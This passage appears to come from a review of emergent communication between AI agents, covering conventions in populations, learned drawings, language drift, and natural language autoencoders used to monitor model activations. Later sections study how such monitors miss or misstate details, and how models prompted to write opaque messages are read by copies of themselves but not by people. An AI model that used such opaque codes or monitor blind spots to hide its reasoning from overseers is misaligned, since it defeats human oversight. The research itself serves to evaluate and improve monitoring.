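If eight of ten agents send symbol 71 for a certain face and the other two send symbol 93, the conventionality for that round is (8 × 7 + 2 × 1) / 90, or 64%.

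The next table gives results for ten agents and ten faces per round after two million rounds of training. With fixed roles, half of the agents always spoke and the other half always listened.

| Agents | Rounds won (%) | Conventionality (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Both roles, with imitation | 97 | 83 |
| Both roles, no imitation | 99 | 68 |
| Fixed roles | 89 | 14 |
| Fixed roles, with imitation | 86 | 19 |

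Most of the agreement came from agents playing both speaker and listener. Imitation added about 14 points for agents with both roles and five for those without. In populations with a 95% success rate, conventionality was 74% with both roles and 16% with fixed roles. Agents with fixed roles needed about 20 million rounds to reach that rate, compared with 500,000 for agents with both roles. Listeners in the fixed-role populations had to learn each speaker's own symbols, as Michel and colleagues' analysis predicts.

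A small vocabulary can force even agents with fixed roles to agree. Their conventionality was 81% with ten symbols, which were too few for the game, and 6% with 500. Agents with both roles used between 31 and 35 symbols for nearly everything whenever at least 35 were available, so an experimenter who doesn't know how many symbols a task requires would have less to tune.

The researchers also varied how often agents learn. Two agents commonly play a whole batch of rounds before either one is updated. In populations of 100, this lowered both success and conventionality, and larger batches lowered them further. Long runs with one partner may encourage an agent to specialise in communicating with that partner.

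Conventions also held in populations of up to 1,000 agents. Agents in groups of 10, 100 and 1,000 each played about 100,000 rounds. Success fell slightly as groups grew, from 99.0% to 97.4% to 95.9%, while conventionality stayed between 91% and 92%. The test was easy, with everyday photographs and only two candidates per round. In another run of the same game, ten agents needed only about four symbols for 95% of their messages. Getting a thousand agents to agree on the 30 or so symbols of the face game would be much harder.

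### Newcomers and what the symbols mean

When a population agrees on its messages, a new agent learns them faster. Toquebiau and colleagues trained populations of 100 agents, with different amounts of imitation, to describe one of three colours until they won 95% of rounds. They then added an untrained agent that only listened. This agent took about 10,000 rounds to reach 95% success in populations without imitation, and fewer than 5,000 in those that imitated most.

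The saving has two possible sources. Populations that imitated more agreed more, so a newcomer received the same symbol for a given colour more consistently. They also used fewer symbols. In ten-agent runs of the colour game, imitation cut the number of symbols that made up 95% of messages from about 20 to nine. Toquebiau and colleagues credit both effects, but the experiment doesn't separate them. Comparing populations with equally large vocabularies but different levels of agreement would show how much agreement contributes.

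A person would still need a dictionary to understand the symbols, and its entries would be awkward to use. Toquebiau and colleagues compared the symbols for faces with attributes that people had recorded for each photograph. Symbol 71 went with traits including smiling, youth and blond hair, while symbol 93 went with being male, grey-haired and not young. The symbols stood for types of face, each a bundle of traits that tend to occur together. None stood for smiling alone, so symbol 71 is hard to apply to a smiling old man. Messages of one symbol can't be compositional, so this experiment shows that a population can agree on a code that has no internal parts.

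### Agreement within a population and understanding between populations

All these tests paired agents that had some connection in training. Agents on opposite sides of Michel and colleagues' ring never met, but a chain of neighbours linked them, and training made each pair of neighbours' codes more similar. Toquebiau and colleagues' newcomers had thousands of rounds to learn. We can't tell from either result how well an agent would communicate with a member of a separate population.

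An agent that learned arbitrary symbols in one population would communicate poorly with members of another. The relabelling argument for pairs also applies to populations, so two populations could each have 100% conventionality and still assign their symbols in unrelated ways. Greater agreement within each population doesn't help its members understand the other.

Training in populations can still make it easier for agents to communicate with new partners if they can practice together. A newcomer to a population that shares one code has to learn only that code, whereas a newcomer to a population with private codes has to learn a separate one for each speaker. But two separate populations can understand each other without practice only if their messages have some meaning that neither population invented.

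### Drawings instead of symbols

Kim looked for such meaning in drawings. The sender saw a picture and drew 20 straight lines, and the receiver saw the drawing and ten candidate pictures. The program that turns line coordinates into an image is differentiable, so gradients can flow from the receiver back to the sender. In the main experiments, the sender and receiver saw different pictures of the same class, such as two different handwritten sevens, so copying the details of one picture helped little.

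Kim trained 16 separate groups for each group size. Every agent could both draw and interpret, and every agent in a group played with all the others. Then Kim paired senders and receivers from different groups without any further training. With $M$ groups of $N$ agents, zero-shot mutual intelligibility is the average success over all such pairings:

$$\mathrm{ZMI} = \frac{1}{M(M-1)N^2} \sum_{g \neq g'} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \sum_{n'=1}^{N} P\big(\text{success} \mid \text{sender } n \text{ from } g,\ \text{receiver } n' \text{ from } g'\big).$$

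Larger groups take longer to train, so the same amount of training for every group would have favoured some sizes over others. Kim instead stopped training each group when its members reached a set success rate with one another. The rate was 0.95 for handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and 0.60 for small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10), compared with 0.10 for guessing. Any difference in how well groups play with strangers therefore doesn't come from some groups being better at the game itself.

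| Pictures | Agents per group | Success with strangers | Success within the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1 | 0.23 | 0.95 |
| Handwritten digits | 256 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Small photographs | 1 | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Small photographs | 64 | 0.46 | 0.60 |

When an agent played only with itself, as a group of one, strangers understood its drawings only slightly better than by guessing. In the largest groups, agents playing with strangers kept about 94% of their advantage over guessing on digits and 72% on photographs. The median for digits was 97%, higher than the mean, so most groups understood each other almost perfectly and a minority did much worse.

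The improvement with group size also appeared on faces, with 10 or 30 lines instead of 20, with five candidates instead of ten, and with higher or lower stopping points. Larger networks brought no comparable improvement, so the gain came from the number of partners rather than the group's total computing power.

Senders and receivers both needed varied partners. When one receiver trained with many senders, or one sender with many receivers, success with unfamiliar partners rose far more slowly than in groups where everyone played with everyone. Kim suggests that the single agent acts as an anchor, so the others can adapt to its quirks.

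These receivers learned from all the senders in their group, an arrangement that let symbol-using senders keep private codes. Kim infers from the amount of training that this didn't happen with drawings. The number of sender-receiver pairings grows with the square of the group size, but total training grew only in proportion to the group size, so each agent needed about the same amount in a small group as in a large one. If receivers had been memorising each sender's private drawings, each agent should have needed more training in larger groups.

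As groups grew, drawings of the same picture also varied more within groups and less between them. In the largest groups, two drawings by members of one group were not much more alike than two by members of different groups. Judged only by uniformity within groups, the protocols would have seemed to get worse, even though agents became easier for strangers to understand.

### Why resemblance helps

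Reward alone doesn't favour drawings that look like their targets, since a group that swapped its drawings of a 1 and a 0 would win just as often. But resemblance makes some pairings of drawings with pictures easier to learn than others, because a drawing, unlike a symbol, has a shape, and networks that process images respond to similar shapes in similar ways. The easier pairings are the same for every group.

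In a group of one, that shared leaning has little influence compared with the accidents of early training, because the agent can adapt to its own quirks. In a large group, partners' quirks differ, so an agent gains little by relying on any one partner's, but every agent can use what the pictures themselves suggest. Bullard's team gave agents that had not trained together a shared ranking of messages by cost and of meanings by frequency. Pictures give agents richer shared information, since they can match many drawings with many meanings without ranking either.

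To check whether resemblance was responsible, Kim made reference sketches with a procedure designed only to make a drawing look like its picture. Larger groups produced drawings closer to these references, and agents whose drawings were closer did better with strangers. The correlations between distance from the references and success ranged from −0.50 to −0.74. They are weaker evidence than they appear because they pool agents from groups of all sizes. Resemblance and success both rise with group size, so they would correlate even if resemblance contributed nothing. Comparing agents from groups of the same size would be a better test.

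Agents from different groups were also similar to each other, since all the groups had the same kind of network, the same training pictures and the same drawing program. If the networks' shared biases explain part of the result, agents from different designers may understand each other less well. Handwritten digits are also easy to draw, since people designed them to be written with a few strokes. The lower figures for photographs, which come from smaller groups, are probably a better guide to how well drawings work for objects in general.

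### Why people still couldn't read the drawings

Even the largest groups' drawings looked highly abstract to people. The measurements show that the drawings moved closer to the reference sketches, but not that they ended up similar to them. The agents had to draw so that receivers that process images as they do could tell ten classes apart, and any features that achieve this earn the full reward. A person expects a drawing of a horse to have a head and four legs, but a receiver may recognize it from just a certain slant in one corner.

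Kim concludes that making drawings readable to people will probably take more than larger groups. One candidate is the extra training term that made Mihai and Hare's sketches easier to interpret. An agent trained with this term could play the game successfully with a person. Mihai and Hare also found that drawings became easier to explain when the agents' visual systems gave more weight to shape, and that changing the game's objective could make the drawings more like pictograms or more symbolic. A follow-up, *Shared Visual Representations of Drawing for Communication* (2021), compares how well people can interpret drawings made with further versions of the training term and visual system. Kim's agents had no such term, so it remains open whether large groups would make the readable sketches more widely understood or drift away from them.

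Messages that resemble their referents can lose that resemblance with use. *Emergent Graphical Conventions in a Visual Communication Game* (2021) studies agents whose sketches turn into abstract graphical signs as they keep communicating. An outsider who could have recognised the early sketches would have to learn the later signs from examples, as with the shorthand in Tan and colleagues' records.

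People go through a similar progression. In *Quantifying the Emergence of Symbolic Communication*, a teacher had to convey a logical formula to a student using only the movements of a car in a computer game. Players relied first on movements that pointed to things, then on movements that resembled them, and finally on arbitrary ones, which were the hardest to establish. By then they had signs for ideas such as "understand" as well as "square". A stranger might recognise a square traced by the car, but "understand" has no shape to trace, so a stranger would have to learn that sign from someone who already used it.

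## Starting from human language instead

Agents that start with a human language already have a large vocabulary, a compositional grammar and meanings that other speakers share, so they don't have to invent their own signs. In principle, a new partner or a person could follow their messages from the first round. But it is hard to keep the language intact while the agents train for a task.

Lazaridou and colleagues tried an early version of this in their game with two photographs. The sender alternated between playing the game and learning to label pictures with their usual names, much as the Go program AlphaGo combined self-play with learning from human games. The agents again communicated perfectly, but now they used all 100 symbols, and people could read many of the symbols because they matched the labels.

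*Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (2020) turned the idea into a general research programme in which agents train on human text to learn how to form sentences and play a game to learn what is worth saying. In its experiment, the text was picture captions and the game was a referential game.

### How task reward pulls words away from their meanings

Agents that know a human language tend to move away from it as they train for a task, which researchers call language drift. Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, built a game to measure it. One agent translates a French sentence into English, and a second agent translates that English into German. Both agents first learn their tasks from human translations. The first agent's reward in the game is the log-probability that the second agent gives to the correct German sentence, regardless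 of whether the English is correct.

The relabelling argument therefore applies here too. If the first agent swapped the words "elephant" and "lion" and the second agent swapped them back, the reward would be the same. The agents start training with English, but the reward doesn't stop them from changing what the words mean.

Lee and colleagues tested two additions to the reward:

$$R = \log p_B(\text{German} \mid \text{English}) + \beta_{LM} \log p_{LM}(\text{English}) + \beta_G \log p_G(\text{picture} \mid \text{English}).$$

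The first term is the original task reward. The second is a language model's score for how plausible the message is as English. The third is a score for how well the message fits a photograph of the scene, given by a program that matches captions with pictures. The weights $\beta_{LM}$ and $\beta_G$ set how much the second and third terms count. The next table gives BLEU scores, which measure from 0 to 100 how much a translation overlaps with a human one.

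| Training in the game | French to English | French to German, through English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| Only the second agent learns | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Both learn from the task reward | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| Both learn, with the picture score | 14.2 | 26.2 |
| Both learn, with the language-model score | 23.6 | 27.7 |
| Both learn, with both scores | 24.8 | 28.1 |

The first agent's English score fell by more than half as its language drifted, but the pair scored only about two points higher in German than a pair whose first agent couldn't change. Pairs that kept most of their English did better at the task than the pair that drifted, so the drifted code wasn't a better language for it. Lee and colleagues suggest that the added scores help by narrowing the space of messages the agents have to search.

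Despite the paper's title, the language-model score accounted for most of the reduction in drift. The picture score alone barely reduced it, and adding the picture score to the language-model score raised the English score by only one to two points. But plausible English isn't enough, as the researchers illustrate with a message meant to convey two elephants and a lion. With no constraint on wording, agents might send "floopy globber". With only the language-model score, they might send "democracy is a political system", which is readable but unrelated to the animals. With both scores, they might send "a pair of elephants and a large feline".

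Drift doesn't always look like nonsense. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, list three forms that earlier experiments had produced:

- Structural drift removes grammar that the task doesn't need, so that "is it a cat?" becomes "is cat?".
- Semantic drift changes the meaning of words, so that "an old teaching" refers to an old man.
- Functional drift separates words from actions, as when an agent agrees to one trade and then makes another.

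A person could probably still follow a message with structural drift. Semantic and functional drift are more dangerous, because the message may look normal.

### Keeping the language during training

The simplest remedy is to keep training the agents on human examples while they play. Supervised self-play does this by adding the loss on human data to the loss from the game. Its success depends on the human data, which may be scarce or only loosely related to the task.

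Seeded iterated learning, the method that Lu and colleagues proposed, needs human data only at the start. It adapts the iterated learning that earlier researchers had used to make invented codes more regular:

1. A student agent starts with the human language.
2. A copy of it, the teacher, plays the game for a limited number of steps and gets better at the task.
3. The teacher produces messages for many inputs, and the student learns to imitate them, again for a limited number of steps.
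4. The student's receiver adjusts to the new messages, and the cycle repeats with a new teacher.

During the short imitation phase, a student picks up regular patterns quickly and odd, specialised ones slowly, as in the mathematical model by Jarvis's team. It therefore tends to retain the teacher's systematic improvements but not its quirks. The student also continues from the previous student instead of starting from scratch, as it would in ordinary iterated learning, so it keeps most of the language.

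Lu and colleagues first tested this on 3,125 objects with five properties of five values each. A toy language with a separate word for each of the 25 values stood in for human language. After pretraining, the agents conveyed about 65% of the properties correctly and used the right word about as often. Training them on the game alone, or with supervised self-play, raised both figures on unseen objects, but task success ended up higher than correct word use. The receiver must therefore have recovered some properties from words that were wrong in the original language, which is a small private code. Seeded iterated learning did better than both. Agents that started without the language learned to play but almost never used the words correctly.

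In the French–German game, Lu and colleagues also report less drift and better translation than with the other methods. But a follow-up, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020), found that supervised self-play could collapse late in training and that seeded iterated learning made human sentences less probable under the agents' model. Combining the two methods reduced both problems.

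These experiments compare the agents' words with the correct words, so they can detect changes in grammar and meaning. They would miss functional drift, because an agent that describes a deal correctly and then breaks it would still get a perfect language score.

A later approach trains agents with human language from the start. Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to act in a simulated world and, at the same time, to produce and understand human-language descriptions of what they observed. These agents did better on several tasks than agents that invented their own protocols. They also cooperated better with new partners and were better able to interact with people.

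Agents trained on the same descriptions in separate runs learn the same word meanings, which probably explains the result for new partners. This approach requires someone to supply correct descriptions of what the agents see.

### Language models and people learning an artificial vocabulary

Large language models can already use human languages, and they can learn a game from instructions and examples in a prompt. In *Searching for Structure*, Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and Verhoef (2024) had two instances of Llama 3 70B play a referential game with an invented vocabulary for 27 items, which differed in shape, colour and number (one to three copies). The labels, such as "watopo", had no internal structure.

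The models' weights didn't change. Each agent had a list of 15 items and their labels in its prompt, and whenever it produced a new label for an item, that label replaced the old one. When an agent had to label a target, its prompt left out the target's own entry, so it had to generalise from the other items.

The listener chose among four candidates, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Pairs succeeded about 70% of the time in the first of four rounds and about 75% in later ones. Their labels also became more regular. In the most structured vocabulary, labels ending in "pepi" referred to two copies, and "sunupepi" meant two copies of the first shape. But the agents had largely stopped marking colour, so they used the same label for blue and orange. On average, only 62% of the labels for the 27 items were distinct.

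Passing vocabularies down eight generations of agents made them easier to reproduce but also longer and more ambiguous. The share of distinct labels fell from 71% to 52%, and success in the game didn't improve. Languages passed between people also lost distinctions in the first of Kirby's 2008 experiments. The longer labels are less human-like. Kouwenhoven and colleagues attribute them to the lack of pressure on memory, since a model can consult its whole vocabulary in the prompt.

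In *Shaping Shared Languages*, Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025) then had people play the same game. Fifteen pairs consisted of two people. In another 15, a person played with Llama 3 after being told that the partner was human, which nine of the 15 believed. Pairs of people improved from 52% in the first round to 80% in the last. Mixed pairs reached 66%, below the other groups but far above chance.

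People's labels were also shorter and more varied than the models', and 84% of them were distinct. Mixed pairs produced vocabularies closer to those of two people than to those of two models. Kouwenhoven and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model was the more flexible partner. In every group, more structured labels were associated with greater success.

This is unusually direct evidence that a person and a model can build a shared code. But they had studied the same starting labels and had four rounds of 30 turns to adjust to each other. Someone seeing "sunupepi" for the first time would understand it no better than a word from a code invented by small networks.

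### When fluent models invent words

A fluent model can also depart from ordinary English if its task or instructions push it to. In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*, Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues (2026) prompted four models that handle both images and text, without training them, to play a referential game with ten candidates. Depending on the condition, the sender had to describe the target in plain English, invent a concise language for the pictures, or write messages that the receiver could use but an outside observer would find hard to interpret.

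GPT-4o, the strongest of the four models, invented words even in the plain-English condition when it could send only one word, such as "Surfdog" and "Laptopcat" for photographs. A pair of GPT-4o agents allowed to develop a concise language identified flags 89% of the time with messages of about ten characters, compared with 79% for English messages.

Carmeli and colleagues also tested whether 15 people and the four models could follow GPT-4o's messages about artificial flags without having seen the vocabulary it had invented. The table gives the percentage of rounds in which they chose the right flag, where guessing would give 10%.

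| Outsider | Plain English | Concise language | Deliberately opaque language |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 85 | 43 | 31 |
| Average of the four models | 80 | 47 | 33 |
| GPT-4o | 97 | 71 | 53 |

People lost about half their accuracy when the sender switched to the concise language. Part of that loss comes from length, since the concise messages had one word and the others had five. The opaque messages were as long as the English ones, so length can't explain why people did worst with the opaque language.

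GPT-4o understood the invented messages much better than people did. Its advantage was larger when the receiver also looked at the pictures and invented its own language, as the sender had. With this setup, in the opaque condition with flags, a GPT-4o receiver reached 71% with a GPT-4o sender, while receivers from two other model families reached 43% and 22%. Copies of one model seem to arrive at similar words from the same pictures and instructions, so their agreement does not show that a person would understand the message.

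The researchers asked the models to invent languages, so this experiment doesn't show that task reward would lead such models away from English. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be better at inventing and reading such languages.

### English descriptions of a model's activations

In some systems, a reader may learn little from the messages even though they are in fluent English and nobody asks for secrecy. A language model internally represents the text it processes as lists of numbers called activations. A natural language autoencoder translates one activation into a short English explanation. One network, the verbaliser, writes the explanation, and another, the reconstructor, tries to recover the activation from it. Researchers have proposed using these explanations to monitor models for misbehaviour, because people can read them.

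Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, analyses the method as a reconstruction game, with the verbaliser as sender and the reconstructor as receiver. The two networks first learn from explanations that another language model has written, so their protocol starts as English. They then train together to minimise

$$1 - \cos\big(\mathrm{AR}(z), h\big),$$

where $h$ is the activation, $z$ is the explanation, $\mathrm{AR}(z)$ is the reconstruction, and the cosine is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction. Researchers have judged these systems mainly by how well they reconstruct activations.

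Denamganaï applies the relabelling argument to whole English texts to prove that no such score can guarantee what a reader learns. If the verbaliser consistently replaced true claims with false ones and the reconstructor changed them back, no reconstruction score would change, but a person who took the explanations at face value might believe the false claims.

The proof shows what could happen, but not whether better reconstruction goes with better explanations in the systems that training produces. An experiment by Zhang and Turner, which Denamganaï discusses, gives some reason to doubt that it does. They started one autoencoder on implausible explanations and another on ordinary ones. After training, the two reconstructed activations almost equally well, accounting for 68% and 70% of the variation. But a language model judged only 0.7% of the first system's claims plausible, compared with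 7.6% of the second's. The second system's share had been 21% before the joint training.

### Right conversation, wrong details

Monitoring calls for a different game from the one in training. A monitor reads the explanation and has to tell a true account of the model from false ones, much as the receiver in a referential game tells the target from distractors. Denamganaï tested this with the published autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, using 96 conversations, and Gemma-3-12B, using 93.

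For each conversation, a language model wrote short, true descriptions of its topic, the kind of exchange, and what the user and the assistant did. The model then wrote up to eight false versions of each description by changing one or two claims. For example, in one description the user created a "reality-shifting" adventure, and in a false version the adventure was "time-traveling". In an easier test, the false candidates were descriptions of other conversations.

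A reader's score is the share of false accounts that it ranks below the true one. The reader might, however, spot an edited sentence without using the explanation at all. Denamganaï therefore repeated each test with an explanation from the wrong conversation and calculated

$$\text{gain} = \frac{A - F}{1 - F},$$

where $A$ is the score with the right evidence and $F$ the score with the wrong evidence. The gain is 0 if the evidence adds nothing and 100% if it allows a perfect ranking. For example, a language model that read Qwen's explanations scored 0.615 with the right ones and 0.563 with the wrong ones, a gain of 12%.

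The next table gives the gains for Qwen, in percent. All the readers were programs used in place of people. A reconstructor acts as a reader by comparing its reconstruction from the explanation with those from each account. The linear probe is a simple formula that predicts a numerical summary of the conversation from the activation.

| Evidence and reader | Finding the right conversation | Finding the true account | Finding the true account, reworded |
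|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript, language model | 94.7 | 99.7 | 91.8 |
| Explanation, language model | 73.3 | 12.0 | 12.5 |
| Explanation, Qwen's own reconstructor | 58.4 | 17.8 | 2.0 |
| Explanation, Gemma's reconstructor | 63.6 | 18.1 | 7.3 |
| Activation, linear probe | 73.6 | 17.3 | 4.9 |

Readers of the explanations could usually tell which conversation they were about. When all the candidates described the right conversation and differed only in a claim or two, readers did little better with the true explanation than with a wrong one. Denamganaï then paraphrased the true explanation but not the others (last column). The gains of the reconstructors and the probe became statistically indistinguishable from zero, so these readers had mostly responded to wording. Only the language models kept a significant gain. The one that read Gemma's explanations gained about 25% with or without the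 paraphrasing.

A reader of the transcript did almost perfectly, partly by design, because a model that had read the same transcript had already removed any alternatives it couldn't reject. The result still shows that the missing details were in the text the monitored model received. Denamganaï also proves that, for facts the conversation settles, an explanation can't contain more information than the activation, which can't contain more than the transcript.

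Private conventions don't explain the poor results. Gemma's reconstructor read Qwen's explanations at least as well as Qwen's own reconstructor did, although it had never trained with Qwen's verbaliser. There was some evidence of a private code in the other direction, since Gemma's reconstructor gained 12 points more from Gemma's explanations than Qwen's reconstructor did when the accounts kept their original wording. But neither system's explanations let a reader reliably tell true accounts from false ones.

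Denamganaï also had an outside model rewrite Qwen's explanations while preserving their meaning. The typical rewrite moved the reconstruction 2% of the way towards the explanation of a different activation, while shuffling the words moved it 15%. The explanations had stayed close to ordinary English.

Denamganaï conjectures that this happens because the training game never requires an explanation to rule out an alternative. An explanation scores well if it leads the reconstructor close to the activation, and a general summary may be enough for that. This agrees with Ben Zion and colleagues' results on coloured shapes, where training agents to reconstruct made them worse at picking out the target. The details may also be missing from the activation itself, since the linear probe, which reads the activation directly, didn't find them either.

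### Information that the explanation leaves out

A second experiment by Denamganaï separates these two possibilities in one case. The monitored models answered multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt, such as a professor's opinion that the answer was D. Sometimes the hint changed the model's answer, and sometimes the model would have given the hinted answer anyway. The transcripts look alike in both cases, so one can tell them apart only by running the model without the hint.

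A linear probe on the activation just before the answer could partly tell the two cases apart. It ranked a random pair of cases correctly 72 to 73% of the time for Qwen and 76 to 87% for Gemma, depending on the question set. The explanations of the same activations left this information out. They never mentioned a hint, and no reader gained more than 8% from them in judging whether the hint had caused the answer.

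The experiment used explanations from only one point in the text. In a smaller check, explanations taken at the hint reflected its content, whether or not the hint changed the answer. Two other methods of turning activations into text did no better in this test.

### Readable wording and a correct reading

A person can read an autoencoder's explanation at first sight and still be misled by it. Suppose that, in the four-object game, an English-speaking sender says "blue circle" for the red square, and its receiver has learned to pick the red square when it gets that message. The pair wins every time, but anyone who overhears the message will think it means a blue circle.

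Starting from human language can hide failures of interpretation. Readers know that they don't understand an invented symbol such as ba, but when the agents' use of English has drifted, readers have no reason to suspect that they have misunderstood.

The remedies for drift only partly address this. A language-model score keeps the wording readable, and a picture score ties it to what the sender sees, but a message can do well on both and still be too general to interpret correctly. "An animal in a field" is good English and fits a photograph of a lion, but it doesn't specify whether the animal is a lion or an elephant.

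To test for a correct reading of a message, a researcher has to give it to somebody outside the pair, along with false alternatives that differ from the truth in the details that matter. The researcher also needs evidence of the truth that is independent of the message, such as the transcript or the run without the hint. Denamganaï suggests adding a similar contest between true and false accounts to the training of autoencoders, but hasn't tried it. No transcript or repeated run settles what a model plans or intends, so the experiments don't test claims about that.
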